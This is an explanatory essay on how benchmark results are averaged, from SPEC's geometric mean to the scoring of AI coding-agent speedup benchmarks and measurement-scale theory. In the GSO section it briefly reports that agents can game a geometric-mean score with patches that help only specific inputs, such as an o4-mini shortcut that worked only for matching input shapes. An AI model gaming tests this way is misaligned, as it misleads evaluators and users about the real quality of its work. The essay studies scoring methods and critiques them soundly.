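In 1988, the year of Smith's reply, computer manufacturers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit consortium that publishes benchmark suites. SPEC's first processor suite, released in 1989, used the VAX-11/780 minicomputer as its reference machine and combined the ratios with the geometric mean. SPEC has kept the geometric mean through many changes of program and reference machine.

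SPEC (2026) announced the current version in May 2026. It has 52 benchmarks, up from 43, and they include a Python interpreter, a chess program and a model of ocean currents. SPEC divides them into four suites of 12 to 14 programs. In the suites that measure speed, a program's score is its time on the reference machine divided by its time on the machine under test. One game-playing program took 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and 2,956 on another, for a score of 12.70. Testers run the whole suite either three times and use the median, or twice and use the slower result. Each suite's overall score is the geometric mean of its programs' scores.

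SPEC's stated reason for using the geometric mean is the one Fleming and Wallace gave, that the relative performance of any two systems doesn't depend on the reference machine. SPEC has just changed its reference machine to a Lenovo server with an Ampere processor, which, as ServeTheHome noted, ends a long run of reference machines with SPARC processors. Changing the reference multiplies every system's overall score by the same factor. If SPEC used the arithmetic mean of the ratios, the change could also reorder the systems.

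SPEC also warns buyers that no standard benchmark replaces testing their own applications. This weakens the objection that its averaging rule doesn't predict anyone's running time, since SPEC presents the score only as a comparison.

Researchers still make the mistake that Fleming and Wallace criticised. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024), a guide for computing researchers, calls it surprisingly common. In the guide's example, a modified system is 2.6 times faster than the original by the arithmetic mean of the speedups, but 2.6 times slower by the arithmetic mean of the inverse ratios. The two systems are equally fast by the geometric mean. The guide compares the mistake to a shopkeeper averaging the discounts on two items to work out what a customer owes.

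### The workload behind each average

David Patterson and John Hennessy, whose textbooks taught many engineers to measure performance, accepted that the geometric mean is the only consistent way to combine normalised times. But in *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to one of those textbooks, they objected that it doesn't predict how long a workload will take. In their example, which uses Smith's running times, computers 1 and 2 tie on the geometric mean, but computer 2 finishes the two programs 9.1 times faster. The computers would take equally long only if program 1 were run a hundred times as often as program 2.

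Patterson and Hennessy add that for three or more computers, there is generally no workload that matches the geometric means. In Smith's example, if program 1 runs a hundred times for each run of program 2, computers 1 and 2 both take 1,100 seconds, as their equal geometric means require. Computer 3 is the slowest at 2,020 seconds, but on the geometric mean it is 1.58 times as fast as either of the others.

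This objection is strong for anyone who reads the score as a measure of time, but weaker for someone who wants to know how a machine compares on a typical program, because that question is not about the total time of any workload.

The arithmetic and harmonic means each correspond to a definite workload. John, in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, worked out which one. Her example has five programs, each timed on an old system and an improved one:

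| Program | Old time | New time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 250 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 250 | 200 | 1.25 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1.11 |

The overall speedup is 2,000/1,800, or 1.11. John proved that the overall speedup always equals the harmonic mean of the individual speedups when each program is weighted by its share of the old time, and the arithmetic mean when each is weighted by its share of the new time. Leaving out the weights therefore means assuming that the shares are equal.

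| Average of the five speedups | Result | When it equals the speedup in total time |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic, weighted by old times | 1.11 | The programs run exactly as timed |
| Harmonic, unweighted | 1.32 | Every program takes equally long on the old system |
| Geometric, unweighted | 1.52 | No fixed rule: the workload varies with the systems |
| Arithmetic, unweighted | 1.81 | Every program takes equally long on the new system |

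All three unweighted means are well above 1.11 here because the longest program is the one that became slower, and replacing one of these means with another would not fix that.

John's result also justifies using the arithmetic mean of rates, which Smith had dismissed as useless for predicting performance. Suppose a computer spends half of each day on digital logic simulation and the other half on chemistry. Its average rate over the day is the arithmetic mean of its two rates. Smith's computer 1 would then perform the most operations, at an average of 50 mflops, although nearly all of them would belong to program 1. This reverses Smith's ranking because he fixed the amount of work and let the time vary, while this example fixes the time and lets the work vary.

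John argued that the geometric mean should not be used to summarise a benchmark suite. Running times add up, she reasoned, so an average based on addition should summarise them. The geometric mean suits quantities that multiply, such as the gains of successive stages in an amplifier. Her argument assumes that a summary is meant to describe the suite's total time, which defenders of the geometric mean reject.

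### Benchmarks as a sample

The computer architect John Mashey tried to settle the dispute in *War of the Benchmark Means* (2004) by distinguishing two kinds of analysis. In a workload analysis, someone knows which programs a computer will run and how often, so the total time can be calculated with algebra. In a relative performance analysis, such as SPEC's, the programs are examples of a wider range of software, so the problem is statistical.

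Mashey found the lognormal distribution useful for the statistical problem. Ratios are lognormal if their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal curve. The geometric mean then estimates the median ratio, so a machine should do better than its geometric mean on about half of all similar programs. Mashey recommended reporting the geometric mean with a standard deviation and a confidence interval suited to the lognormal distribution.

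In the RISC I example, Z's geometric mean time is 0.99 times M's. Treating the five programs as a random sample with lognormal ratios gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 1.75 for this ratio. The results vary too much across the five programs to give any basis for ranking the two machines, whichever average is used.

The weak point in this defence is that SPEC doesn't draw its sample of programs at random. For the 2026 suites, it ran a public search and chose 24 of 33 candidates after checking, among other things, that they could run on many kinds of computer. A confidence interval shows how much the result might vary with other programs chosen in the same way, but it can't correct for a selection that differs from what people actually run.

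### How often the choice matters

The dispute would matter little in practice if the three means nearly always produced the same ranking. Citron, Hurani and Gnadrey (2006), in *The Harmonic or Geometric Mean*, compared them on SPEC CPU2000 results and found that the choice made little difference.

Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, disagrees. He plotted the arithmetic and harmonic means of SPEC throughput scores for more than 9,000 machines. The two means were strongly correlated, but some pairs of machines ranked in the opposite order when the mean changed. For example, a Supermicro server had a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC server, but the NEC server's harmonic mean was 19% higher. A buyer who used the wrong mean could choose the less suitable machine.

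His example shows that large reversals can occur on real machines. It is weaker as a reply to Citron and colleagues, who asked about the harmonic and geometric means. He compared the arithmetic and harmonic means, which lie further apart and so can more easily rank machines differently. One striking pair among 9,000 machines also doesn't show how often a buyer would encounter a reversal.

*Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (2025), a Spanish textbook on computer performance, compares two closely matched machines on 12 programs, using ratios to a reference machine:

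| | Computer B | Computer C |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of ratios | 9.74 | 10.19 |
| Geometric mean of ratios | 9.60 | 9.59 |
| Harmonic mean of ratios | 9.45 | 8.94 |
| Total time, seconds | 2,010.3 | 2,166.1 |

C leads B by 5% on the arithmetic mean, trails it by 5% on the harmonic mean and ties with it on the geometric mean. The gaps between the means imply that C's ratios are about twice as spread out as B's. B also has the shorter total time, but readers couldn't work that out from the ratios alone, because it depends on how long each program runs.

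### The renewed attack on the geometric mean

Eeckhout (2024) revived Smith's side of the argument in *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup*. He considers the geometric mean of speedups meaningless because it doesn't measure how much faster any workload will run, and he recommends one of two versions of the harmonic mean instead. The "equal-work" version assumes that every program performs the same amount of work. The "equal-time" version assumes that every program takes the same time on the old system, which is John's condition for using the unweighted harmonic mean of speedups. The score of AlgoTune, the AI coding benchmark that takes a harmonic mean of speedups, describes total time only under the equal-time assumption.

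The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions. If Smith's computer 1 is the old system and computer 2 is the new one, the speedups are 0.1 on program 1 and 10 on program 2.

- With equal work, total time falls from 1,001 seconds to 110, so computer 2 is 9.1 times faster.
- With equal time on computer 1, the harmonic mean of 0.1 and 10 is 0.198, so computer 2 is about five times slower.

If computer 2 is the old system instead, computer 1 is rated five times slower under the equal-time version. In 1986, Fleming and Wallace objected to this dependence on the reference machine. The equal-work version avoids it, but requires defining what counts as an equal amount of work in a compiler and a chess program. If the version is named, readers can at least see which assumption they are accepting.

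Nematallah defends SPEC's rule against Eeckhout. He argues that adding up running times makes sense if a user runs the programs one after another and wants the whole set to finish sooner. But the programs in a benchmark suite are independent, and their lengths don't reflect their importance. On the Supermicro server, SPEC's Perl program takes 503 seconds and its video encoder takes 113, but that doesn't make Perl 4.5 times as important. If a 10% improvement should count the same on every program, the geometric mean is the right choice.

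Nematallah rejects the lognormal argument for the geometric mean, however. The distribution of the ratios matters when someone wants a typical value, such as the best estimate from repeated measurements of the same thing. Someone ranking two machines on a fixed suite should ask which changes in performance ought to count equally, and that doesn't depend on the distribution. His objection doesn't apply to Mashey's question of how machines would compare on programs outside the suite, for which the spread of the results does matter.

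Nematallah reduces the choice to a short procedure. The user first decides which quantity matters, such as running time or energy, and whether relative or absolute changes in it matter more. For relative changes, the user takes the geometric mean. For absolute changes, the user takes the arithmetic mean if the measured scores are proportional to the quantity and the harmonic mean if they are inversely proportional to it, with weights where the programs differ in size. The procedure, which he presents as a way to settle the question "once and for all", determines the formula only after the user has decided whether a second saved on one program is worth as much as a second saved on another. Smith disagreed with Fleming and Wallace on that point.

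That question has since come up in research on how much time AI saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) constructs an example in which an AI tool slows people down on short tasks and speeds them up on long ones. Tasks take 10.5% longer with the tool when measured by the geometric mean of the time ratios, but total working time falls by 10.4%.

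## Averaging the speedups achieved by coding agents

Several benchmarks now test whether AI coding agents can make existing programs faster. An agent edits a working program, and the testers check that the new version still gives the right results, then time it against a reference version. Each agent ends up with dozens or hundreds of speedups, and the benchmarks' designers disagree about how to average them, much as computer engineers did in the 1980s.

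### Speedups that hide a slowdown

GSO is a suite of 102 tasks from ten software projects, including NumPy and pandas. Each task comes from a human developer's change that made the code faster, and has several performance tests. In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) rejected the geometric mean for combining these tests because a huge gain on one can hide a loss on another. If an agent makes one test ten times slower and another a thousand times faster, the speedups are 0.1× and 1000×, and their geometric mean is 10×. Their harmonic mean is 2/(10 + 0.001), or about 0.2×. If both tests originally took an hour, they would now take just over ten hours in total instead of two, so the harmonic mean correctly gives the overall speedup for anyone who has to run both.

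Shetty and colleagues add that agents do make such changes and can therefore "game" the geometric mean. They show how an agent could do this, but give little evidence that any did. They describe patches (sets of code changes) that help only with particular inputs. In one, OpenAI's o4-mini gave a NumPy text-padding function a shortcut that worked only when its inputs had matching shapes. A patch like that could speed up one test enormously and do nothing for the others. But Shetty and colleagues give no speedups for individual tests, GSO counted this patch as a failure, and their appendix on metrics only repeats the hypothetical speedups of 0.1× and 1000×.

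They also considered a "risk-adjusted" geometric mean, exp(μ − γσ²/2), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the log speedups and γ sets the penalty for unevenness. They rejected it because a large gain should never lower an agent's score, and under this formula it can. With γ = 1, a patch with speedups of 0.1× and 1000× on two tests scores 0.00025×, while a patch that makes both tests ten times slower scores 0.1×.

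GSO uses the harmonic mean only to decide whether an agent has solved a task. An agent solves a task if its code gives correct results and its harmonic mean speedup over the developer's version is at least 0.95×. The headline score is the share of tasks solved, so a large speedup on one task can't make up for failing another.

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses the geometric mean. In this benchmark, models and agents write kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on an AI chip. It covers 210 operations and times each new kernel against existing library code. Zang, Tao and colleagues take the geometric mean of the speedups across each operation's test cases, then across operations, so that an operation with more test cases doesn't get more weight. They defend the geometric mean with an example of two speedups,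 0.5× and 2×. The arithmetic mean is 1.25×, which suggests an improvement, but the geometric mean is 1×, because halving one speed and doubling the other cancel out.

This is a good argument against the arithmetic mean, but not against the harmonic mean, which is 0.8×. With these speedups, two one-hour tests would take two hours and half an hour, so the total would rise from two hours to two and a half. But if the old and new code traded places, the harmonic mean would still be 0.8×, so each version would appear slower than the other. The geometric mean avoids this inconsistency. GSO would fail an agent whose code had these speedups relative to the developer's, while a geometric mean would pass it.

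| Speedups on two tests | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× and 1000× | 500× | 10× | 0.2× |
| 0.5× and 2× | 1.25× | 1× | 0.8× |
| 0.75× and 1000× | 500× | 27× | 1.5× |

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the last pair to show that the harmonic mean can hide a slowdown too. One test took a third longer, yet the harmonic mean of the two speedups is 1.5×. The smallest speedup caps the harmonic mean, which limits how large a slowdown it can hide. With two tests, the mean can exceed 1× only if both speedups are above 0.5×. With ten tests, one could run almost ten times slower and the mean could still exceed 1×, if the other nine became fast enough.

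### What to do with failures

A program that gives wrong results has no meaningful speedup, so each benchmark needs a rule for scoring failures. This rule can affect the scores as much as the choice of mean.

KernelGenBench calculates speedups only from the operations that were solved. In its main results, the agent AutoKernel running the model Qwen3.5-27b has the highest overall speedup, 1.02×, but solved only 47% of the operations. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87% and has a speedup of 0.78×. Zang and colleagues warn readers not to rank methods by these figures, because each one covers a different set of operations.

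Their matched comparisons show how misleading such a ranking can be. Claude Code and OpenCode, both running the model GLM-5.0, have the same geometric mean speedup, 1.23×, on operations from vLLM, a program for running language models. On only the operations that both agents solved, the geometric mean is 1.12× for OpenCode and 0.84× for Claude Code, so OpenCode's kernels are on average 1.33 times as fast.

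*PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,854 tasks, each with a slow program and an expert's faster version. It scores a model by the share of the expert's time saving that the model achieves. If the original takes 10 seconds, the expert's version 2 and the model's version 4, the model has saved 6 seconds to the expert's 8 and scores 75%. A program faster than the expert's scores 100%, and one that is wrong or slower than the original scores zero.

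Under this formula, failures should sharply lower a model's average, but the published averages cover only what Jing and colleagues call comparable tasks. Kimi K2.6 produced correct programs for just 4% of tasks but averages 62%, while GPT-5.4 produced them for 71% and averages 66%. If every failure counted as zero, Kimi K2.6 could average at most 4%.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi et al., 2025) scores a failed patch as if the agent had left the code unchanged. Scores are relative to the expert's speedup, so if the expert made the program 5 times faster, a failed patch scores 0.2. This makes sense because a user can discard a broken patch and keep the old program. A user can also discard a slow patch, but *SWE-fficiency* scores that patch at its actual speed. A correct patch that halves the program's speed therefore scores 0.1 on the same task, less than a patch that breaks the program.

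### Comparing agents with experts

Ma and colleagues consider the harmonic mean most appropriate for these ratios, citing Smith and Eeckhout, who argue for it based on total running time. When the ratios compare an agent with an expert, the harmonic mean reflects total time only if the expert's versions of all the programs take equally long to run. In that case, a program that the expert made 100 times faster would originally have taken 50 times as long as one that the expert made twice as fast. Failing on the first program therefore lowers an agent's score far more than failing on the second.

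In the original results, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225. The reciprocal of this score, 4.4, means that its programs took on average 4.4 times as long as the expert's. Chen and colleagues found that a few tasks on which the agent did very badly account for most of this average, so its programs did not necessarily take that long on a typical task.

GSO reports the share of tasks solved. Ma and colleagues chose not to, because that score can't separate agents well when they are all near 0% or all near 100%. They also wanted to keep rewarding agents that surpass the experts, which the harmonic mean does only weakly. If an agent's patch goes from matching the expert's speed to running twice as fast, its time relative to the expert's falls from 1 to 0.5. Replacing a failed patch with one that matches an expert's 5× speedup cuts the relative time from 5 to 1, which lowers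 the average relative time eight times as much.

AlgoTune's harmonic mean instead uses speedups relative to a reference implementation of each numerical function, so the penalty for failing doesn't depend on the size of an expert's improvement.

### Why time saved gives the same order as the harmonic mean

Accelerate Bench has 32 tasks adapted from scientific software and supercomputing competitions, such as simulating the airflow around a wing or assembling a genome. Each agent combines a model with a harness, the software that lets the model edit files and run commands. Agents have eight hours per task. Version 1.1 compares 16 agents.

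The score for a task is the fraction of running time saved. If the original program takes B seconds and the agent's version takes T seconds, the fraction saved is r = 1 − T/B. Programs that fail or run slower score zero. The main score, R, is the arithmetic mean of r over the 32 tasks.

This looks like a different kind of measure from an average speedup, but it ranks agents in exactly the same order as the harmonic mean:

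1. Let s be the speedup B/T, counted as 1× if the program fails or runs slower. Then r = 1 − 1/s on every task.
2. Rearranging gives 1/s = 1 − r.
3. The average of 1/s over all the tasks is therefore 1 − R.
4. The harmonic mean is one divided by the average of 1/s, so it equals 1/(1 − R).

If an agent saves a fraction R of the time on average, its harmonic mean speedup is 1/(1 − R), so average savings of 50% give 2× and 75% give 4×. Because 1/(1 − R) rises with R, the arithmetic mean of time savings and the harmonic mean of speedups rank agents in the same order. The name of the mean therefore tells readers little unless they also know whether the benchmark averages time savings or speedups.

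Counting failures as 1× also removes the need for a floor. Since 1/s can't exceed 1, a single failure lowers an agent's score by at most 1/32 of the maximum, or 3.1 percentage points.

The geometric mean treats large speedups very differently, because every doubling of speed counts equally.

| Speedup | Time saved | Doublings of speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10× | 90% | 3.3 |
| 100× | 99% | 6.6 |

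Raising an agent's speedup on a task from 1× to 10× increases the time saved from 0% to 90%, while raising it from 10× to 100× adds another 9 percentage points. Both steps increase the geometric mean of the speedups by the same factor.

### Reversals in Accelerate Bench

The table shows the seven agents that saved the most time in version 1.1. Applying the formula above to the published scores gives the harmonic means.

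| Agent | Time saved | Harmonic | Geometric | Tasks failed or below 1.25× | Tasks at 10× or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.07× | 3.83× | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 2.46× | 3.94× | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 1.97× | 2.42× | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 1.89× | 2.40× | 8 | 3 |
| Hy4-Preview | 45.2% | 1.82× | 2.31× | 9 | 2 |
| Hy4 | 45.0% | 1.82× | 2.41× | 8 | 2 |
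| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 1.74× | 2.47× | 10 | 4 |

Sonnet leads Opus by 8 points on time saved, but Opus is 3% ahead on the geometric mean. Kimi K3 rises from seventh on time saved to third on the geometric mean. Opus and Kimi K3 both have more failures, more small gains and more very large speedups than the agents they overtake. Across all 16 agents, the two measures rank 12 of the 120 pairs in opposite orders, and three more pairs tie on one of the measures as published.

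Three of Opus's five poor results come from runs that the provider's safety system stopped after flagging them as cybersecurity or biology. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures. On the other 29 tasks, Opus cut the time by 65.6%.

Opus's three stopped runs did not cause the reversal. Liu and colleagues calculate that Opus would score 65.2% if Sonnet's results replaced those runs. This implies that Sonnet saved an average of about 62% of running time on those three tasks and about 68% on the other 29, where it still beats Opus. Sonnet's harmonic mean speedup on the three tasks is therefore about 2.6×, and its geometric mean there must be at least as high. Its geometric mean on the other 29 tasks is then at most 4.0×, compared with 4.5× for Opus, so leaving out the three tasks increases Opus's lead on the geometric mean.

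Version 1.0 produced a similar reversal among 12 agents. GPT-6 Astra led on time saved, with 40.3% against Hy4-Preview's 36.5%, but Hy4-Preview led on geometric mean speedup, with 2.13× against 2.11×. Hy4-Preview is a model from Tencent, whose researchers built the benchmark.

Hy4-Preview's lead of about 1% in the geometric mean depends on a single task, solving a large system of equations whose structure allows a fast direct method. Astra saved 97% of the time on this task and Hy4-Preview saved 99%, to the nearest percentage point. This difference of about 2 points changes the average saving across the 32 tasks by only 0.06 points. But a saving that rounds to 97% is a speedup of at most 40×, while one that rounds to 99% is at least 67×, so Hy4-Preview's program was at least 1.67 times as fast as Astra's. The 32nd root of 1.67 is 1.016, so the task raised Hy4-Preview's geometric mean by at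 least 1.6% relative to Astra's. If the two agents had tied on this task, Astra would have led on both measures.

Liu and colleagues also scored version 1.0 by the logarithm of the speedup, giving no extra credit for speedups above a cap. They tried five caps between 2× and 32×, and Astra came first with each one. In version 1.1, which has revised tasks and a different testing platform, Astra is ahead of Hy4-Preview on both measures.

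### Replacing the reference program

Accelerate Bench measures speedups relative to the program each task supplies. For version 1.0, Liu and colleagues also compared each agent's speedup with the best that any of the 12 agents achieved on the same task. They still treated a failed or slower program as running at the original speed.

| Agent | Harmonic mean, relative to supplied program | Rank | Harmonic mean, relative to best observed | Rank |
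|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.675 | 1 | 0.790 | 2 |
| Hy4-Preview | 1.574 | 2 | 0.806 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.235 | 11 | 0.211 | 12 |
| Hy3 | 1.108 | 12 | 0.394 | 11 |

Hy4-Preview moves into first place and Kimi K3 falls to last. Kimi K3 failed the equation-solving task, where the best observed speedup was 89.46×. Relative to the supplied program, this failure counts as 1× and contributes 1 to the sum of reciprocals, about 4% of Kimi K3's total. Relative to the best result, it counts as 1/89.46 and contributes 89.46, which is 59% of the total and more than the other 31 tasks combined.

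The geometric mean can't change the order in this way because the choice of reference cancels out, as Fleming and Wallace showed for machines. This holds here only because Liu and colleagues left the new ratios unchanged. If they had again raised every ratio below 1× to 1×, all the agents would have tied, because none can beat the best observed result.

The best observed speedup is an extreme choice of reference. In version 1.1, Liu and colleagues tried a milder one: the supplied programs with better build and runtime settings but the same source code. This lowered the agents' scores by 0.5 to 2.4 points, and only agents within half a point of each other changed places. A reference that is far faster than the original on a few tasks, as an expert's version can be in SWE-fficiency, is much more likely to change how agents rank by harmonic mean.

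### How firm the rankings are

The reversals hold for the recorded speedups, but different runs or tasks could produce different reversals. The scores in version 1.1 come from one run per agent on each task. Liu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 32 tasks at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores. Sonnet's 8-point lead over Opus has a 95% interval of 0.0 to 17.3 points. Below these two agents, no agent is clearly ahead of the one ranked just below it, and only 64 of the 120 pairs of agents have an interval that excludes zero.

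These intervals account only for variation in the choice of tasks. Rescoring the same programs changes an agent's score by about 1.5 points, and independent runs differ more, with standard deviations of 2.5 points for Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. In version 1.0, Hy4-Preview scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in its three rounds, the last almost equal to the 40.3% Astra scored in its only run.

Opus's lead on the geometric mean is fragile too. If Opus's speedup on one task had been 2.5 times smaller, Sonnet would have led on both measures.

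Ma and colleagues argue that the ranking differences on SWE-fficiency reflect real gaps in ability, because remeasuring the same patches changes scores by less than 0.5%. But each agent attempted each task only once, so this figure excludes variation between attempts. That was the larger of the two sources of variation for both agents that Accelerate Bench ran repeatedly.

### Choosing an average for a purpose

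Time saved is the natural measure for someone with a fixed set of programs to run, such as a research group that pays for computer time. Equal weights are appropriate if each program originally takes the same number of hours. Suppose a group has two programs that take 100 hours each. One agent makes both programs twice as fast, and another leaves the first alone and makes the second 16 times faster. The group would need 100 hours with the first agent's versions and about 106 with the second's. The harmonic mean correctly ranks the first agent higher, at 2× to 1.88×, while the geometric mean ranks the second higher, at 4× to 2×.

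If the first program takes 50 hours and the second takes 150, the first agent's versions still take 100 hours in total, but the second agent's take about 59. A group that knows its workload should therefore weight each program's saving by the hours that program takes, rather than rely on a published score with equal weights.

The geometric mean is better for measuring the factor by which an agent tends to speed programs up when nobody knows how long each one will run. It also suits people who plan to use a program much more once it is fast. Raising a speedup from 50× to 100× saves only another 1% of the original time, but it halves the time each future run takes, which matters to a scientist who intends to run a simulation thousands of times. However, one exceptional result can decide the ranking, as it did between Astra and Hy4-Preview.

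Someone who maintains a library for many users may instead need a no-regression condition, which rejects any patch that slows a test down. Neither mean can guarantee that every test avoids a slowdown. Liu and colleagues examined 421 correct programs with separate timings for each input. Of the 342 that were faster overall, 102 were slower on at least one input, 28 of them by more than 5%. Slowdowns were rare among programs with larger gains, affecting 8 of the 175 that reached a 1.25× speedup and none of the 107 that reached 2×.

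Some of these slowdowns may be timing noise, since only one of the eight new programs was slower than its original in every repeated timing. A no-regression condition therefore needs a tolerance as well as a threshold. When Liu and colleagues timed the 32 supplied programs against themselves in version 1.1, the results ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×, so a rule with no tolerance would have rejected unchanged code.

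## Which averages a measurement scale permits

A benchmark should rank models the same way whether it reports running times in seconds or minutes. Measurement theory generalizes this requirement into a test that an average passes only if it keeps the models in the same order under every change of scale that still describes the results correctly. The test rules out some averages for some kinds of scores, but it permits the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means for scores that share a unit and a true zero.

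### Four types of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed in 1940. They had used a loudness scale by the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens as their test case, and Stevens thought they were arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) distinguished four types of scale by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

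| Scale type | Changes allowed | What carries information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-for-one swap of labels | Only whether two labels are the same | Football players' numbers |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number and add a constant | Order and relative differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Order, differences and ratios | Length |

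Elo ratings are on an interval scale. Adding 100 points to every model's rating doesn't change any prediction about which model beats which, so a rating of zero has no special meaning.

Stevens held that researchers should use only statistics that remain valid under the changes a measurement scale allows. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains, inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so no conclusion about length should depend on which one someone picked.

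Later theorists applied the test to statements, calling a statement meaningful if no allowed change of scale can change whether it is true. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, give the example of 80°F, which looks like twice 40°F. In Celsius the same temperatures are 26.67° and 4.44°, so "twice as hot" is meaningless on either scale. A meaningful statement can still be false, such as a person's claim to weigh 1,000 times as much as last year, which is false in both kilograms and pounds.

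On a leaderboard, the statement to test is that one model's average is higher than another's. The 1959 version of Stevens's list of permitted statistics, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, assigns the arithmetic mean to interval scales and above, and the geometric and harmonic means to ratio scales. That list works for repeated measurements on one scale, but it is a poor guide for leaderboards because they combine several tasks. Which averages are permitted then also depends on whether the scale of one task can change while the others stay the same.

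### What each kind of score allows

The table gives the results for the main cases. These results assume that the average is continuous, so a tiny change in a score never makes it jump, and that raising a model's score on a task never lowers its average. The last row also assumes that all tasks count equally.

| What could have been different | Example | Averages that always keep their order |
|---|---|---|
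| One unit for all tasks | Running times in seconds or minutes | All three means, and many others |
| A separate unit for each task | Times divided by a reference machine's | Weighted geometric means |
| One unit for all tasks, a separate zero for each | Temperatures in Celsius or kelvins | Weighted arithmetic means |
| A separate unit and zero for each task | Temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, chosen city by city | None that uses more than one task |
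| The numbers attached to shared grades | "Poor", "fair" and "good" | The median, the minimum and other fixed positions in the sorted list |

When all running times share one unit, converting them from minutes to seconds multiplies all three means by 60 for every model, so the ranking stays the same. The same is true of every power mean. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, gives a converse result that among averages of Kolmogorov's transform-and-average type, only the power means, including the geometric mean, scale by the same factor as the values being averaged. Smith and those who preferred the geometric mean for running times in seconds therefore could not have settled their argument by appealing to the scale type.

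When each task has its own unit, changing one unit can reverse whether the arithmetic mean rises or falls. Welsch shows this in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* with Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean fell from 258 to 255, which looks like an improvement. Expressing phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage makes its figures ten times as large, and the mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls with either unit, from 253.5 to 249.0 in the first case and from 801.6 to 787.4 in the second.

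If all tasks count equally, no other average works. To see why, suppose model 1 scores 20 and 80 on two tasks, and model 2 scores 40 on both.

1. Assume that the average ranks model 1 higher.
2. Double both models' scores on the first task and halve them on the second. These are only changes of unit, so model 1 must still rank higher. Model 1 now has 40 and 40, and model 2 has 80 and 20.
3. The average therefore ranks 40 and 40 above 80 and 20.
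4. Since the tasks count alike, 80 and 20 must rank level with 20 and 80. So 40 and 40 ranks above 20 and 80, which contradicts the assumption.

Assuming that model 2 ranks higher leads to a contradiction in the same way, so the two models must tie. Both have a geometric mean of 40. The argument works for any two scores and their geometric mean. In a longer list, replacing the highest and lowest scores with their geometric mean therefore does not change the model's rank. Repeating this brings all the scores ever closer to the geometric mean of the whole list. By continuity, the model ties with one that has exactly that score on every task, so the geometric mean determines the order.

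If the tasks need not count alike, weights become possible. *Determining merged relative scores* contains the general theorem. A continuous formula keeps its order under separate changes of unit if and only if it is a steadily rising or steadily falling function of

x₁^c₁ × x₂^c₂ × … × xₙ^cₙ

where the exponents are constants. If a higher score never counts against a model and the average of identical scores is that score, the exponents are weights that add up to 1 and the formula is a weighted geometric mean. Fleming and Wallace's proof of 1986 needed their stronger multiplicative condition, but here it is enough that the ranking survives.

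In *On the possible merging functions* (1989), Aczél and Roberts studied many such combinations of conditions for merging several people's numerical judgements into one. Their conditions include agreement (identical judgements merge into that judgement), symmetry (everyone's judgement counts equally) and homogeneity (doubling every judgement doubles the result). In many cases the arithmetic mean was the only formula that met the conditions, and in even more cases the geometric mean was the only one.

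The theorem applies only when no information outside the scores lets us convert them to a common unit. For example, phosphorus and nitrogen both feed the excess plant growth that harms lakes, and a kiloton of phosphorus has about ten times the effect of a kiloton of nitrogen. Welsch points out that this ratio makes it possible to convert one into the other and add them. Running times in seconds already share a unit, so engineers have to use the geometric mean only when they have nothing but the normalised results.

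The only average a scale permits can still be unsuitable. Welsch acknowledges that a policymaker may want a different trade-off between pollutants from the one that average implies. That policymaker has to supply an exchange rate between the pollutants, because an index that meets the invariance requirement cannot include one.

When tasks share a unit but each has its own zero, a task's zero can be moved by adding a constant to every model's score on that task. This raises every model's arithmetic mean by the same amount, so the order stays the same. The four-step argument above also works with adding and subtracting in place of multiplying and dividing, and it then shows that the arithmetic mean is the only average permitted.

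Ebert and Welsch (2003), in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, compare temperatures in two cities on two days:

| | 15 May | 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 20°C | 30°C |
| New York | 27.5°C (81.5°F) | 18°C (64.4°F) |
| Arithmetic mean, both in Celsius | 23.75 | 24.0 |
| Arithmetic mean, Berlin in Celsius and New York in Fahrenheit | 50.75 | 47.2 |
| Geometric mean, both in Celsius | 23.5 | 23.2 |
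| Geometric mean, both in kelvins | 296.9 | 297.1 |

The arithmetic mean ranks 1 June ahead whenever both cities record temperatures on the same scale, but it fails when they use different units. The geometric mean ranks the days differently in Celsius than in kelvins, even though the two scales have units of the same size and differ only in where zero lies.

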